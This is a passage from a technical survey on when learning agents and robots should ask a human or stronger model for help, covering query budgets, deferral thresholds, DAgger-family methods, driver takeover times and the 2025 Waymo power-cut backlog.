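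Developers who have some access to the expert or the new tasks face an easier problem. The DuoAI guide suggests that even an imperfect solution to YRC-0 could greatly reduce the supervision they need. For example, they could choose a threshold in rehearsal and then correct it with a few real trials. When Danesh and colleagues compared inputs for the oracle, adding the raw observation helped most in Procgen and CLIPort, where scenes are visually complex. It made little difference in MiniGrid, apparently because the novice's internal features already contained most of the relevant information.

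### Simulated experts and fixed prices

The experts in YRC-Bench are trained networks and hand-written programs, which respond immediately and don't get tired or distracted. Danesh and colleagues chose them for speed and consistency, but the software would also allow human experts. Until someone tests it with humans, the results show only how to coordinate two programs, one of which is reliably better at the task.

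The tasks are also separate episodes, and the environment resets after each one. Some Procgen runs last around 800 steps, long enough for an early mistake to matter much later. But the benchmark doesn't test an agent that works with the same expert for months while the agent, the expert and the conditions all change.

The price of an expert step is the same throughout a run, although in practice it can depend on the moment. A doctor is harder to reach in the middle of an operation than between appointments. Changing who is in control also costs nothing in YRC-Bench. Nguyen (2025), in *DuoAI*, a Python package that builds on the benchmark, added a charge for each change of control. The reward on each step becomes

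rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ) − α · B (if the expert acts) − β · B (if control has just changed hands),

where B is a base penalty and β is the weight on switching. With B = 0.2, α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, each expert step costs 0.08 and each switch 0.10. Ten expert steps in one block in the middle of a run involve two switches and cost 1.00 in total. Ten single steps scattered through the run involve 20 switches and cost 2.80, so a random baseline that scores well in YRC-Bench could do much worse under this formula.

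## Query budgets and how they change the results

YRC-Bench limits help by penalizing its use. An operator could instead set a target rate, such as help on 10% of steps averaged over many runs, or a cap, such as ten queries in any one run. The same novice with the same signal may need a different deferral policy under each kind of limit.

### When a price and a target rate give the same policy

Suppose an agent meets five kinds of case equally often, and an expert's help would improve the result by 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 points respectively. If the operator allows help on 40% of cases, the agent does best by asking about the two kinds with the largest gains. An agent with no limit that loses 4 points per query would ask about the same two kinds, since only their gains exceed 4. Any penalty between 3 and 6 points leads to the same choice.

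*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves the general version. Let Δ(x) be the expected gain from asking in case x, π(x) the probability of asking, and b the target rate. The problem is to maximize E[π(x)Δ(x)] while keeping E[π(x)] at or below b. Every query uses up the same amount of the allowance, so the best policy asks about cases in descending order of gain until nothing is left. This amounts to asking whenever Δ(x) reaches some threshold λ. The threshold is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that turns a limit into a charge:

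E[π(x)Δ(x)] − λ(E[π(x)] − b) = E[π(x)(Δ(x) − λ)] + λb.

The term λb is the same for every policy, so dropping it leaves the problem of an agent with a penalty of λ per query. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) calls λ the shadow price of the budget, a term from economics. If some queries use more of the budget than others, the agent should ask when Δ(x) − λc(x) is positive, where c(x) is the amount that query uses. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) gives this rule for deciding when a small language model should pass a request to a large one.

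A budget may have no matching price when many cases gain the same amount from help. Suppose the operator in the example allows help on 30% of cases. A price just under 6 produces requests on 40% of cases, and a price just over 6 produces requests on 20%. To reach 30%, the agent has to request help on a random half of the cases where the gain is 6. *Classification with Costly Features as a Sequential Decision-Making Problem* (2019) adjusts its price automatically to meet a target, but it can only learn deterministic policies and can end up oscillating around the target.

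Operators usually know how many queries they can allow, but not which penalty per query, λ, will produce that number. *TARC* (2025), a method for limiting how often a robot's controller makes a new decision, finds λ during training by raising it when the average number of queries is above the target and lowering it when the average is below.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, search for the price before they train the deferral policy. Their agent is a small language model that carries out household tasks from ambiguous instructions, and a stronger model can take over individual steps. Success earns 1 and each request costs r. The agent should ask when

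extra chance of success > r × extra requests,

where the extra requests include any later ones that follow from asking now. The method tries values of r until the expected number of requests meets the budget. Each try takes minutes because it uses a table of recorded transitions instead of new runs. In five of six settings, though, the agent made more requests on test tasks than the method had predicted, and in one it made 2.2 per task instead of 1.1. A budget met on paper still needs checking in use.

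### A cap on the total

The number of queries can vary widely between runs even when the average meets the budget. An agent that averages ten queries per run may make none in most runs and forty in a few. This is fine if a call centre can handle the variation, but not if the agent's only expert has time for ten questions.

*BudgetMLAgent* (2024) uses the simplest kind of cap. A cheap language model plans a machine-learning project and has a fixed number of "lifelines", which are calls to a more expensive model. When these run out, the option to ask for help disappears from its list of actions. The agent gets no guidance on when to save a lifeline.

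The cost of a query under a cap is the loss of a later one. Let V(t, k) be the best expected total from step t onwards with k queries left. The agent should ask at step t if the gain from asking now exceeds

V(t + 1, k) − V(t + 1, k − 1),

the value of still having that query at the next step. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) connects this to the "bid price" in revenue management, where a seller decides whether to use capacity now or keep it for later demand. Suppose an agent has one query left, asking now would save 3 points, and there is a 20% chance of a later emergency in which asking would save 50. Keeping the query is worth at least 10, so the agent should not ask yet. At the last step, an unused query is worth nothing and the agent should ask if there is any gain at all. The same doubt can therefore justify a request at one time and not at another, which no fixed price allows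 for.

Other limits fall between an average and a cap. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) lets a household robot exceed its question allowance and penalizes only the extra questions. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) limits the probability of exceeding the budget and uses a separate multiplier for each budget.

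### Ten queries for a hundred steps

Suppose an agent has 10 queries for a run of 100 steps. On every third step up to step 90, it has a minor doubt, and asking would save 1, 2 or 3 points, in rotation. Five of the last 10 steps are dangerous, and asking at each of them would save 50 points. The agent's signal estimates the saving at the current step correctly but gives no information about later steps. The table compares four ways to use the queries.

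| Policy | Queries on minor doubts | Queries on dangerous steps | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at the first doubt | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| One query every ten steps, from a random start (average) | 3 | 0.5 | 31 |
| Ask if the saving is at least 10/k, with k queries left | 7 | 3 | 166 |
| Ask if the saving is at least 20/k, with k queries left | 4 | 5 | 261 |

The agent that asks at the first doubt uses all its queries by step 30. Spacing queries evenly does better, even though it ignores the signal, because it still has queries left near the end, although most of them go to steps where the agent needs no help. Both rising thresholds eventually stop using queries on minor doubts, but the 10/k rule stops too late and has only three queries left for five dangerous steps. The 20/k rule comes within 4 points of the best possible result, 265, and leaves one query unused.

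Saving queries for dangerous steps is the worse choice if those steps never come. Asking at the first doubt would still save 19 points, while the 20/k rule would save 11 and leave six queries unused. The better rule depends on how likely the danger is, so a designer needs some idea of what a typical run looks like. A fixed penalty of 10 per query would also work well in this run, since the agent would ask at all five dangerous steps and nowhere else. In a run with 20 dangerous steps, however, the agent would exceed the cap after the tenth.

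An agent can learn to pace itself if it knows how much of its budget is left. *SeqRoute* (2026) sets one budget for a whole session of requests and decides which of them go to a large language model. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, with the remaining budget among its inputs, called the large model more often when more of the budget was left. A policy trained by imitation hardly responded to the remaining budget and ran out sooner. A hand-written rule avoided running out by almost never calling the large model, but this hardly improved its answers.

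### Why the best method depends on the budget

At a rate of zero, every deferral policy is the novice acting alone, and at 100% every policy is the expert acting alone. Methods can only differ in between. For separate decisions, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* proves that the advantage of any policy over random asking at the same rate b is at most

σ√(b(1 − b)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gain that the policy can predict. The advantage is the covariance between asking and the gain, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, and a yes-or-no choice made at rate b has a standard deviation of √(b(1 − b)). Dividing by b gives the most that good selection can add per query:

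| Rate of asking | Largest advantage per case | Largest advantage per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10σ | 9.9σ |
| 10% | 0.30σ | 3.0σ |
| 50% | 0.50σ | 1.0σ |
| 90% | 0.30σ | 0.3σ |

The timing of each query matters far more when queries are scarce. The formula also shows that if a signal predicts almost nothing about the gain, no rule based on it can do much better than chance. In the paper's data, the available signals explained only about 3% of the variation in gains. The bound doesn't cover tasks in which one query changes the rest of the run, and good timing could matter more in those tasks.

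Which of two detectors performs better can also depend on the query budget. Suppose a novice fails on 30 of 100 cases and the expert would get them all right. Detector A gives its five highest scores to real failures and ranks everything else at random. Half of detector B's top 40 cases are failures, spread evenly among them. With five queries, A prevents five failures and B prevents two or three. With 40 queries, A prevents about 14 and B prevents 20. A developer who tested at only one of these budgets would choose the worse detector for the other.

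Min and colleagues found what looks like such a reversal, but extra help alone may explain it. On 40 pick-and-place tasks, they compared random requests with a rule that asks for help when a step looks difficult. When both asked on about 10% of steps, random requests led to success on 37.5% of tasks and the difficulty rule on 32.5%. At a nominal 30%, the difficulty rule did better, with 57.5% against 50%, but it made 3.2 requests per task while random asking made only 1.5. Their own method reached 60% with 1.6 requests per task, the same success rate as using the stronger model at every step. All these gaps amount to only a few tasks, since each task is worth 2.5 percentage points.

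### What each way of reporting leaves out

Plotting reward against the rate of asking, as the CoinRun study does, shows where one method overtakes another, and nobody has to decide how much reward to subtract for each request. But the plot doesn't show whether any of the help was worth having. Ten requests in a row also count the same as ten separate interruptions, and an average rate can hide runs that went far over the limit.

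Reporting results by query price shows whether asking for help is worth it, but only to operators who know their price. It can also hide how much help the agent used. In the example with five kinds of case, raising the price from 5.9 to 6.1 halves the number of queries the expert must answer but barely changes the net score, because the queries the agent gives up were worth only slightly more than the old price.

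A single score, such as the YRC-Bench average over prices, makes it easy to rank many methods but hides the points where their curves cross. It also builds in a judgement about how help and success trade off. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) measure return on human effort, which is the success rate with help divided by 1 plus the share of episodes in which the expert intervened. A robot that always succeeds but needs help in every episode scores 0.5, the same as one that never asks and fails half the time. Treating the two as equal may be reasonable for a robot that sorts toys, but a hospital would be unlikely to accept it. When comparing failure detectors, Li et al. argue that a single setting is not enough, and they plot accuracy against speed of detection over many settings.

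### ThriftyDAgger: from a budget to thresholds

Earlier robots of this type needed hand-tuned thresholds. ThriftyDAgger, the 2021 method from Hoque and colleagues that detects bottlenecks, was an early attempt to let users state a budget instead. The user sets one number, α, the share of steps on which the robot should request help, and the system works out the thresholds from it.

The robot first learns to imitate expert demonstrations. It then acts on its own while the system records the novelty and risk of every state it visits. Each threshold is a percentile of the recorded values, the 99th if α is 1%. The robot requests help when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold, and the expert keeps control until the robot passes a stricter test. After each episode, the system updates the robot's policy using the expert's actions, and updates the risk estimate using both the expert's and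 the robot's.

When novelty and risk can each trigger a request for help, setting a 1% percentile threshold for each can push the total request rate above a 1% budget. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to thread a ring over a peg, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues describe both rates as roughly within the budget, but together they come to nearly twice the target. The budget also limits only requests, not how long the expert stays in control. In successful training episodes, the expert took an average of 43.6 actions and the robot 60.0, so the expert controlled about 42% of steps under a 1% budget.

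The next table compares ThriftyDAgger with three predecessors. SafeDAgger hands control to the expert when it predicts that its action will differ from the expert's, and LazyDAgger adds a stricter test for returning control to the robot. With HG-DAgger, the human watches and decides when to step in. The last two columns come from a study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots. They played a card-matching game between requests for help, except when using HG-DAgger.

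| Method | Interventions per training episode | Expert actions per training episode | Success alone after training | Successes in the user study | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24/100 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48/100 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 | 5.1 | – |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With either of its two signals removed, ThriftyDAgger succeeded 49 times in 100, so both seem to matter. When a physical surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 trials, HG-DAgger in 10, and a robot trained only on demonstrations in none. With help available, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger each succeeded in all 15.

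The user study is the strongest part of this evidence because it measured how interruptions affected people's other work. The training comparison is harder to interpret. Every method got 10,000 steps in total, but ThriftyDAgger got at least twice as many expert actions per episode as the others, and some of its lead may come from that extra data.

Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as the number of interventions times the sum of the switching delay and the length of an intervention. On the figures in the table, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than SafeDAgger if a switch takes more than about 8 steps of the expert's time, and less of a burden than LazyDAgger if it takes more than about 52. The researchers tested only one budget, 1%, and left the effect of other budgets to future work.

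#### Later comparisons at a fixed budget

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) limited every method to 2,000 steps with the expert. In a driving simulator, the paper's method, AIM, then completed 82% of test drives on its own, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger. In a grid world, AIM reached a 63% success rate with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with all 2,000.

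Cai and colleagues found that ThriftyDAgger kept asking the expert for help in situations the agent had already mastered. AIM learns a score that is high where the agent's action differs from the expert's and falls as the two agree more. Like ThriftyDAgger, AIM sets its threshold at a percentile, so its advantage presumably comes from its better score. A trained network served as the expert in all these tests, and no people took part.

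In Reward-DAgger, a robot asks for help when an estimate of its progress on the task drops or stops rising. Li and colleagues gave each method the same number of expert steps per round of training and tested it on four tasks with a real robot arm. After two rounds, Reward-DAgger stacked blocks successfully in 80% of trials and ThriftyDAgger in 55%, below the 65% achieved before any training. In a task with a slice of bread, Reward-DAgger led 40% to 35% after one round and trailed 45% to 50% after two. Each test had 20 trials, so both gaps in the bread task amount to a single trial. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on when the testing stops.

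All these methods use the query budget where the learner is struggling, whether or not the expert can help. *When and What to Teach* (2026), which studies agents that use websites, estimates from past outcomes whether the expert could succeed where the agent is failing before querying the expert.

### Budgets during training

Learning which expert to ask can itself take many queries. A router is a rule that sends each input to one of several experts, and the standard way to train one is to get an answer from every expert on every training example. With n experts and T examples, that takes nT answers, which is too many if the experts are doctors or expensive AI models.

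The method in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) queries at most one expert per example. It starts with a large set of candidate routers and gradually discards the bad ones. For each example, it picks one expert uniformly at random and checks how much the remaining candidates disagree about sending the example to that expert. The largest difference between their losses, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the probability p of querying that expert. If all the candidates agree, the method skips the query because the answer could not help choose between them.

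This selection overrepresents examples that cause disagreement, so the method corrects for it by giving each answer a weight of n/p. With four experts and a p of 0.2, a given expert answers with probability 0.05 and the answer counts 20 times, which keeps the average correct. The method then discards any candidate whose weighted loss exceeds the current best by more than a margin that shrinks as examples accumulate.

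DeSalvo and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final router's expected loss exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

2(n + 1)√[ (8/(T − 1)) · ln(2T(T − 1)R²/δ) ],

where R is the number of candidates at the start. The bound on the expected number of queries is proportional to

E*·T + (n + 1)√(T ln(RT/δ)),

where E* is the best candidate's loss. If some candidate is perfect, E* is zero and the number of queries grows roughly with √T, or with the logarithm of T in a sharper version of the proof. Otherwise it still grows in proportion to T, though slowly if E* is small. The constant in front of the second bound depends on how quickly the candidates come to agree.

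These are guarantees about the long run. With two experts, 2,048 candidates and a δ of 5%, the first bound is about 1.04 after 10,000 examples, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. After a million examples, the bound is about 0.12.

In experiments on ten standard datasets, the method was about as accurate as the standard one but used only 35–40% as many queries on datasets with two classes and under 30% as many on those with more. Much of that saving comes from asking one expert at a time, which alone cuts the queries to at most 50% with two experts and at most 4% with 26, the most in any of the experiments. Each artificial expert was always right about one class and guessed at random on the others, which probably makes it easier to learn whom to ask.

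The method needs the correct answer for every training example and assumes that a query doesn't affect which example comes next. Neither condition holds for a robot in the middle of a task. Min and colleagues address the second problem by making random requests during training, at seven rates from 0 to 100%, and recording what follows. They can reuse that record for any later budget, but the expert has to answer all the random requests first.

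## Handing control over, taking it back, and learning from the expert

Most experiments with query budgets count requests and let the expert take over immediately. A human expert needs time to work out what is happening before acting, and the agent has to stay safe while it waits. Later, the system has to decide when to return control to the agent, which then has to continue from the state the expert left it in. Even a well-timed request can end badly if any of these steps goes wrong.

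### The request and the wait

Most of the measurements come from cars that drive themselves but ask the driver to take over when they reach the limits of what they can handle. Researchers call the time from the request to that limit the time budget. In the design described in *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions*, the car estimates it as

(distance to the hazard − safe distance) / speed.

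The car compares the time left with the time the driver needs to react, take hold of the controls and steady the car. Suppose it is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a hazard 240 metres away and must stay 30 metres clear of it, which leaves 7 seconds. If the driver needs 8 seconds, the car makes its warning more urgent while it brakes, steadies itself in its lane or avoids the collision on its own.

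Some requests come far too late for any of this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars beyond their limits, and the takeover requests came only about half a second before the cars left their lane.

An agent's simplest option while it waits is to stop. That suits a robot folding cloth, because the cloth stays where it is. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the robot can always pause until the person is ready. But a car that stops in the fast lane may be hit from behind, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over. Chernova and Veloso's simulator paused the traffic, which is impossible on a real road.

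Designers therefore need a fallback that is safe where the agent will be waiting, and a time limit after which the agent stops waiting for an answer. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulated car lets its driver lie back, and sometimes sleep. When the driver is needed, the car raises the seat, sounds a warning every five seconds, and stops after 30 seconds. Sometimes it may be better for the agent not to ask for help. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites work by Butmee's and Pipkorn's groups, who found that drivers could barely steady the car in some situations and recommended that it stop automatically without a request.

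The wait for help also affects which signals are useful. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 210 metres in a 7-second wait, so if the signal rises only once the car is in difficulty, the car travels another 210 metres before help arrives. The agent needs a signal that predicts the difficulty it will be in by then.

### How long people need

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. They counted from the request, or from the event that called for one, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same study show some of the reasons:

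| Condition | Compared with | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget | Short time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | Hands free | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover | First takeover | −1.00 s |
| Warning by sound or vibration | Visual warning only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of warning each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of the time budget suggests that people take longer when they have more time, so a slow response doesn't always mean the driver was unprepared.

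An agent can't plan around the average takeover time, because a minority of drivers take much longer. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. These left an average of about 6 seconds to spare after the driver had taken over. The review proposes that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. The car can also ask too early, since a driver who can't yet see a problem may dismiss the request as a false alarm.

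Drivers also need time to regain control of the car after they take the wheel. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, though regaining control took 21.20 seconds in the worst case. The two averages add up to about 7 seconds, a time budget that many experiments use, so an average driver in this study would have regained control just as that budget ran out.

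In *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, 18% to 26% of participants who were busy with another task took control of the car before looking back at the road. When the car had first prompted them to watch the road, fewer than 2.6% did. This is a good argument for making the request in two stages, starting with one that only asks the expert to pay attention.

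Nearly all of these times come from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. The people timed were also already in the driver's seat. A person who has to walk over to a robot, or read through an hour of an agent's work, will need longer, even if no other requests are waiting.

### Two thresholds for changing control

Suppose a system gives the expert control whenever its estimate of the disagreement between novice and expert is at least 0.30, and returns control to the novice whenever the estimate is lower. Over eight steps the estimates are 0.32, 0.29, 0.31, 0.28, 0.31, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08. Control changes hands six times, and the expert never acts for more than one step in a row.

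A thermostat avoids the same problem by switching the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21. Engineers call the gap between the two settings a hysteresis band. If the system gives the expert control at an estimate of 0.30 but returns it to the novice only after the estimate falls below 0.10, the expert keeps control for all eight steps and control changes hands twice.

The second arrangement uses more of the expert's actions, so it isn't better for every expert. In terms of changes of control, Hoque and colleagues' measure of the burden on the expert is

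B = L × C + D,

where C is the number of changes of control in either direction, D is the number of expert actions, and L is the time one change takes, measured in actions. In the example, one threshold gives 6L + 3 and two give 2L + 8. Two thresholds are less of a burden once a change takes longer than 1.25 actions. A person who needs several seconds to get their bearings is usually well past that point. For a neural network that answers instantly, L is close to zero and the single threshold is cheaper.

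LazyDAgger, from the group that later built ThriftyDAgger, was a response to rapid switching in SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger, a 2016 method, uses one classifier's prediction of disagreement between the novice and the expert to decide both when to ask for help and when to hand back control. LazyDAgger uses the classifier only to decide when to ask. Once the expert is in control, the system compares the expert's action directly with what the novice would have done, and the novice resumes only when the difference falls below a threshold stricter than the one for asking.

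In three simulations of walking and running bodies, Hoque and colleagues found that LazyDAgger reduced changes of control by 79%, 56% and 46% compared with SafeDAgger. In the first simulation, LazyDAgger burdened the expert less than SafeDAgger however long a change of control took. In the second and third, it did so only when a change took longer than 4.3 and 7.6 actions, respectively.

They also tested the two rules on a physical robot with a frozen policy and a human expert. The robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, line it up and fold it into a triangle. It had learned from 20 demonstrations, and each rule got ten trials:

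| Rule | Successes | Changes of control | Expert actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 |

SafeDAgger often took control back before the person had got the cloth past the difficult part. In five of its eight failures the robot was still making progress when it reached the limit of 15 actions. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot didn't ask for help when it should have, which no rule for handing back control can fix. Ten trials is a small sample, but the gap is large. LazyDAgger used a stricter threshold and also measured the disagreement instead of predicting it, so the test can't show how much of the gap comes from each change.

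Agreement with the expert is a useful test for when to hand control back, but it can fail in two ways. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left and the novice would pass it on the right, they disagree although both are correct, and the expert may keep control for longer than necessary. They can also agree in an easy situation, which is little evidence that the novice can handle what comes next. For example, after the expert leaves a blocked motorway for a country road, the novice would steer the same way on a straight stretch, so it gets control back just before a junction unlike any it has seen. Checking whether the state is novel, or letting the expert decide when to return control, would guard against this.

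### Learning from the states the novice reaches

A novice that doesn't learn from the expert's takeovers will keep needing the same help. Most methods for learning from them descend from DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011.

DAgger corrects a weakness of plain imitation. A novice trained only on an expert's demonstrations sees only the states the expert visits. If it strays from the expert's path on 1% of steps, it has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 steps without straying. Its first mistake puts it in a state the demonstrations don't cover, so further mistakes become more likely.

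In DAgger, the novice acts and the expert labels each state the novice reaches with the action the expert would take there. The system adds these labels to the training data, retrains the novice and repeats. If the novice is driving a car and tends to drift towards the kerb, the data soon include many examples of how to steer away from it. But the expert has to label every state, and people find it hard to judge the right action for a machine they aren't controlling. The novice also carries out its own mistakes, because the expert only provides labels.

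SafeDAgger requires fewer expert actions than DAgger and lets the expert take over. It labels each state that has a recorded expert action "unsafe" if the novice's action differs from the expert's by more than a set distance. It then trains a classifier to predict this label from the state alone, since the expert's action won't be available when the agent has to decide whether to ask. The expert takes over when the classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of at least 50%, and SafeDAgger adds the expert's actions to the training data. In the walking simulations, both SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger needed roughly a tenth as many expert actions as DAgger. A developer could train the same classifier for a frozen novice, but not in YRC-Bench's setting, where no expert is available to provide the recorded actions.

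LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the expert's actions during training, so that the expert must demonstrate recoveries from a wider range of states. The novice learned less well without this noise. It would be unsuitable for a surgical robot operating on a patient, and Hoque and colleagues left it out of the cloth trials.

### Who starts the takeover

In human-initiated methods such as HG-DAgger, the expert watches and steps in when needed. Comparing them with agent-initiated methods depends on whether watching counts as work. Cai and colleagues counted it in the driving tests of their adaptive intervention mechanism (AIM). HG-DAgger's expert watched throughout, so a budget of 2,000 expert steps gave the learner only 2,000 steps of driving. It completed 61% of test drives. AIM used the expert only when it asked for help, apart from two supervised runs at the start. Its learner got 7,700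 steps and reached a success rate of 82%, close to the simulated expert's 84%. The extra practice doesn't fully explain the improvement, since ThriftyDAgger's learner got 9,500 steps and did much worse.

AIM asks for help when a learned score is high. Training pushes this score towards −1 for the expert's actions and towards +1 for the learner's action wherever it differs too much from the expert's. Another training term passes high scores back to the steps before a disagreement, so the agent can ask before it makes the mistake. Without this term, success fell from 82% to 57%, which suggests that much of AIM's advantage comes from asking early.

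As the learner improves, its scores fall, and Cai and colleagues say this is why it asks less. That can't be the whole explanation, because the threshold is the 95th percentile of the learner's current scores. If every score fell by the same amount, the threshold would fall too, and the learner would ask as often as before. Shorter takeovers probably account for part of the decrease in asking, because the learner resumes control when its action is close enough to the expert's, and a better learner reaches that point sooner.

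#### A gate trained on people's ratings

AIM assumes that the expert drives well. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, 2025) presents AGSA, a method designed for people who are tired, inexperienced or working over a slow connection. The paper argues that such people can still judge driving better than they can drive.

A separate gating agent decides when the person should take over. The person rates whether the request was justified, drives for a fixed four steps, and then says whether this stretch went better than the previous one. The gating agent uses both answers to learn to estimate the long-term value of asking. The learner receives a reward of −1 for the action just before each takeover and 0 for every other action, so it learns to avoid situations in which the gate requests help. It never imitates the person's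 driving. The learner is only as safe as the gate, because its reward does not discourage types of danger that the gate fails to detect. A car that stood still would get a perfect score unless people's ratings had taught the gate to treat being stuck as a problem.

The researchers tested AGSA with students who were new to the driving simulator, and added random delays to the controls. The learner then drove alone on new roads:

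| Method | Who starts the takeover | Steps needing the person's attention | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | Person | 20,000 | 17% |
| RLIF | Person | 20,000 | 19% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Agent | 17,300 | 0% |
| AGSA | Agent | 7,900 | 40% |

Participants rated the concentration AGSA required at 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.5 for PVP and 4.7 for RLIF. The learner failed 60% of its drives, so it isn't ready for a road, but these results come from real people who were deliberately hampered, whereas AIM's expert was a neural network.

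When a simulated expert kept control of a hopping robot for ten steps instead of four, the learner's average score fell from 94 to 31, and it fell steeply even with the most skilled expert. Xue and colleagues suggest that long takeovers leave the learner with data from states unlike those it reaches alone. LazyDAgger, by contrast, benefited from longer takeovers, perhaps because its novice imitates what the expert does during them. AGSA's learner doesn't imitate the expert, so it mostly loses practice during a long takeover.

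### Shrinking the expert's share

Some methods give the expert a share of the control and reduce it over time, instead of asking for help in particular states. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits training into blocks of 100 steps and, at the start of each block, gives the whole block to the expert with probability λ. This is the random baseline with a learned rate. λ rises if the expert's blocks lead to better results than the learner's and falls if they don't. Comparing single steps would be almost useless, because the result of one action depends mostly on the actions that follow it.

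The method also penalizes the expert's control. Without this penalty, nothing pushes λ down once the learner merely matches the expert. When Affinita and colleagues set the penalty to zero, the expert still had a share of control at the end of training on 13 of 25 movement tasks. With the standard penalty, the learner reached a target score 2.55 times faster than PPO without an expert on the median of those tasks.

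Poor experts lost their share of control sooner. On a pole-balancing task, an expert with an accurate model of the weights involved kept some control for 9.8 million steps, while one whose model underestimated every weight by 90% kept it for 2.2 million. Even an expert that always fails can help. On a simulated frozen lake full of holes, the expert never reached the goal, but it led the learner along a useful route, and the learner later succeeded in 98.5% of attempts. These results concern the speed of learning. Falling through simulated ice does no harm, but a switch that ignores the state offers no protection when a mistake would be dangerous.

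*Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler, fixed schedule. An automated assistant, built from one human demonstration, stands in for the human expert most of the time. Away from objects, where a robot arm has room for error, the assistant's chance of taking each group of eight actions falls from 70% in the first round to 49%, 34% and 24% in the next three. Close to objects, the assistant always acts instead of the novice. A person watches and steps in when the task is about to fail. People carried out about a tenth as many actions as with standard human-initiated methods, and average success rates differed by less than 4 percentage points. One schedule was enough for these four tasks, but Affinita and colleagues tried three schedules on a wider set of tasks and none suited them all.

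### A deferral rule for a novice that keeps changing

With a frozen novice, developers can set a threshold once and keep it until the tasks change. When the novice learns, the deferral rule can go out of date even if the tasks stay the same. Suppose a robot has learned to stop dropping cups, but its new grip makes it spill when it pours. A classifier trained on the robot's old behavior would still call the expert for the grasp but not for the pouring. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger retrain the classifier after every round for this reason, and AIM updates its score and threshold as the novice learns.

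A fall in requests for help can be misleading. Xue and colleagues point out that ensemble uncertainty can drop in a dangerous place after the agent has visited it a few times, whether or not the agent has learned to handle it.

More training won't necessarily correct such errors, because the deferral rule also determines what the novice learns. In LazyDAgger, new expert labels come only from states where the expert is in control. If the classifier wrongly marks a state as safe, the novice acts alone there, and neither it nor the classifier gets the expert label that would correct the mistake. A few requests for help at random moments would uncover some of these mistakes. So would letting the expert step in unasked, as in Chernova and Veloso's driving experiment.

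## Experts who are overloaded, slow or wrong

Most experts in these experiments are programs that answer at once and rarely make mistakes. Human experts have limited time and are sometimes wrong. The clearest public example of overload comes from Waymo, whose driverless taxis can send questions to remote human agents, who give advice but don't drive the cars.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they have made the safest choice. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the confirmation requests spiked, creating a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited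 for replies. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

City officials examined the disruption at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one reply to the city took almost an hour.

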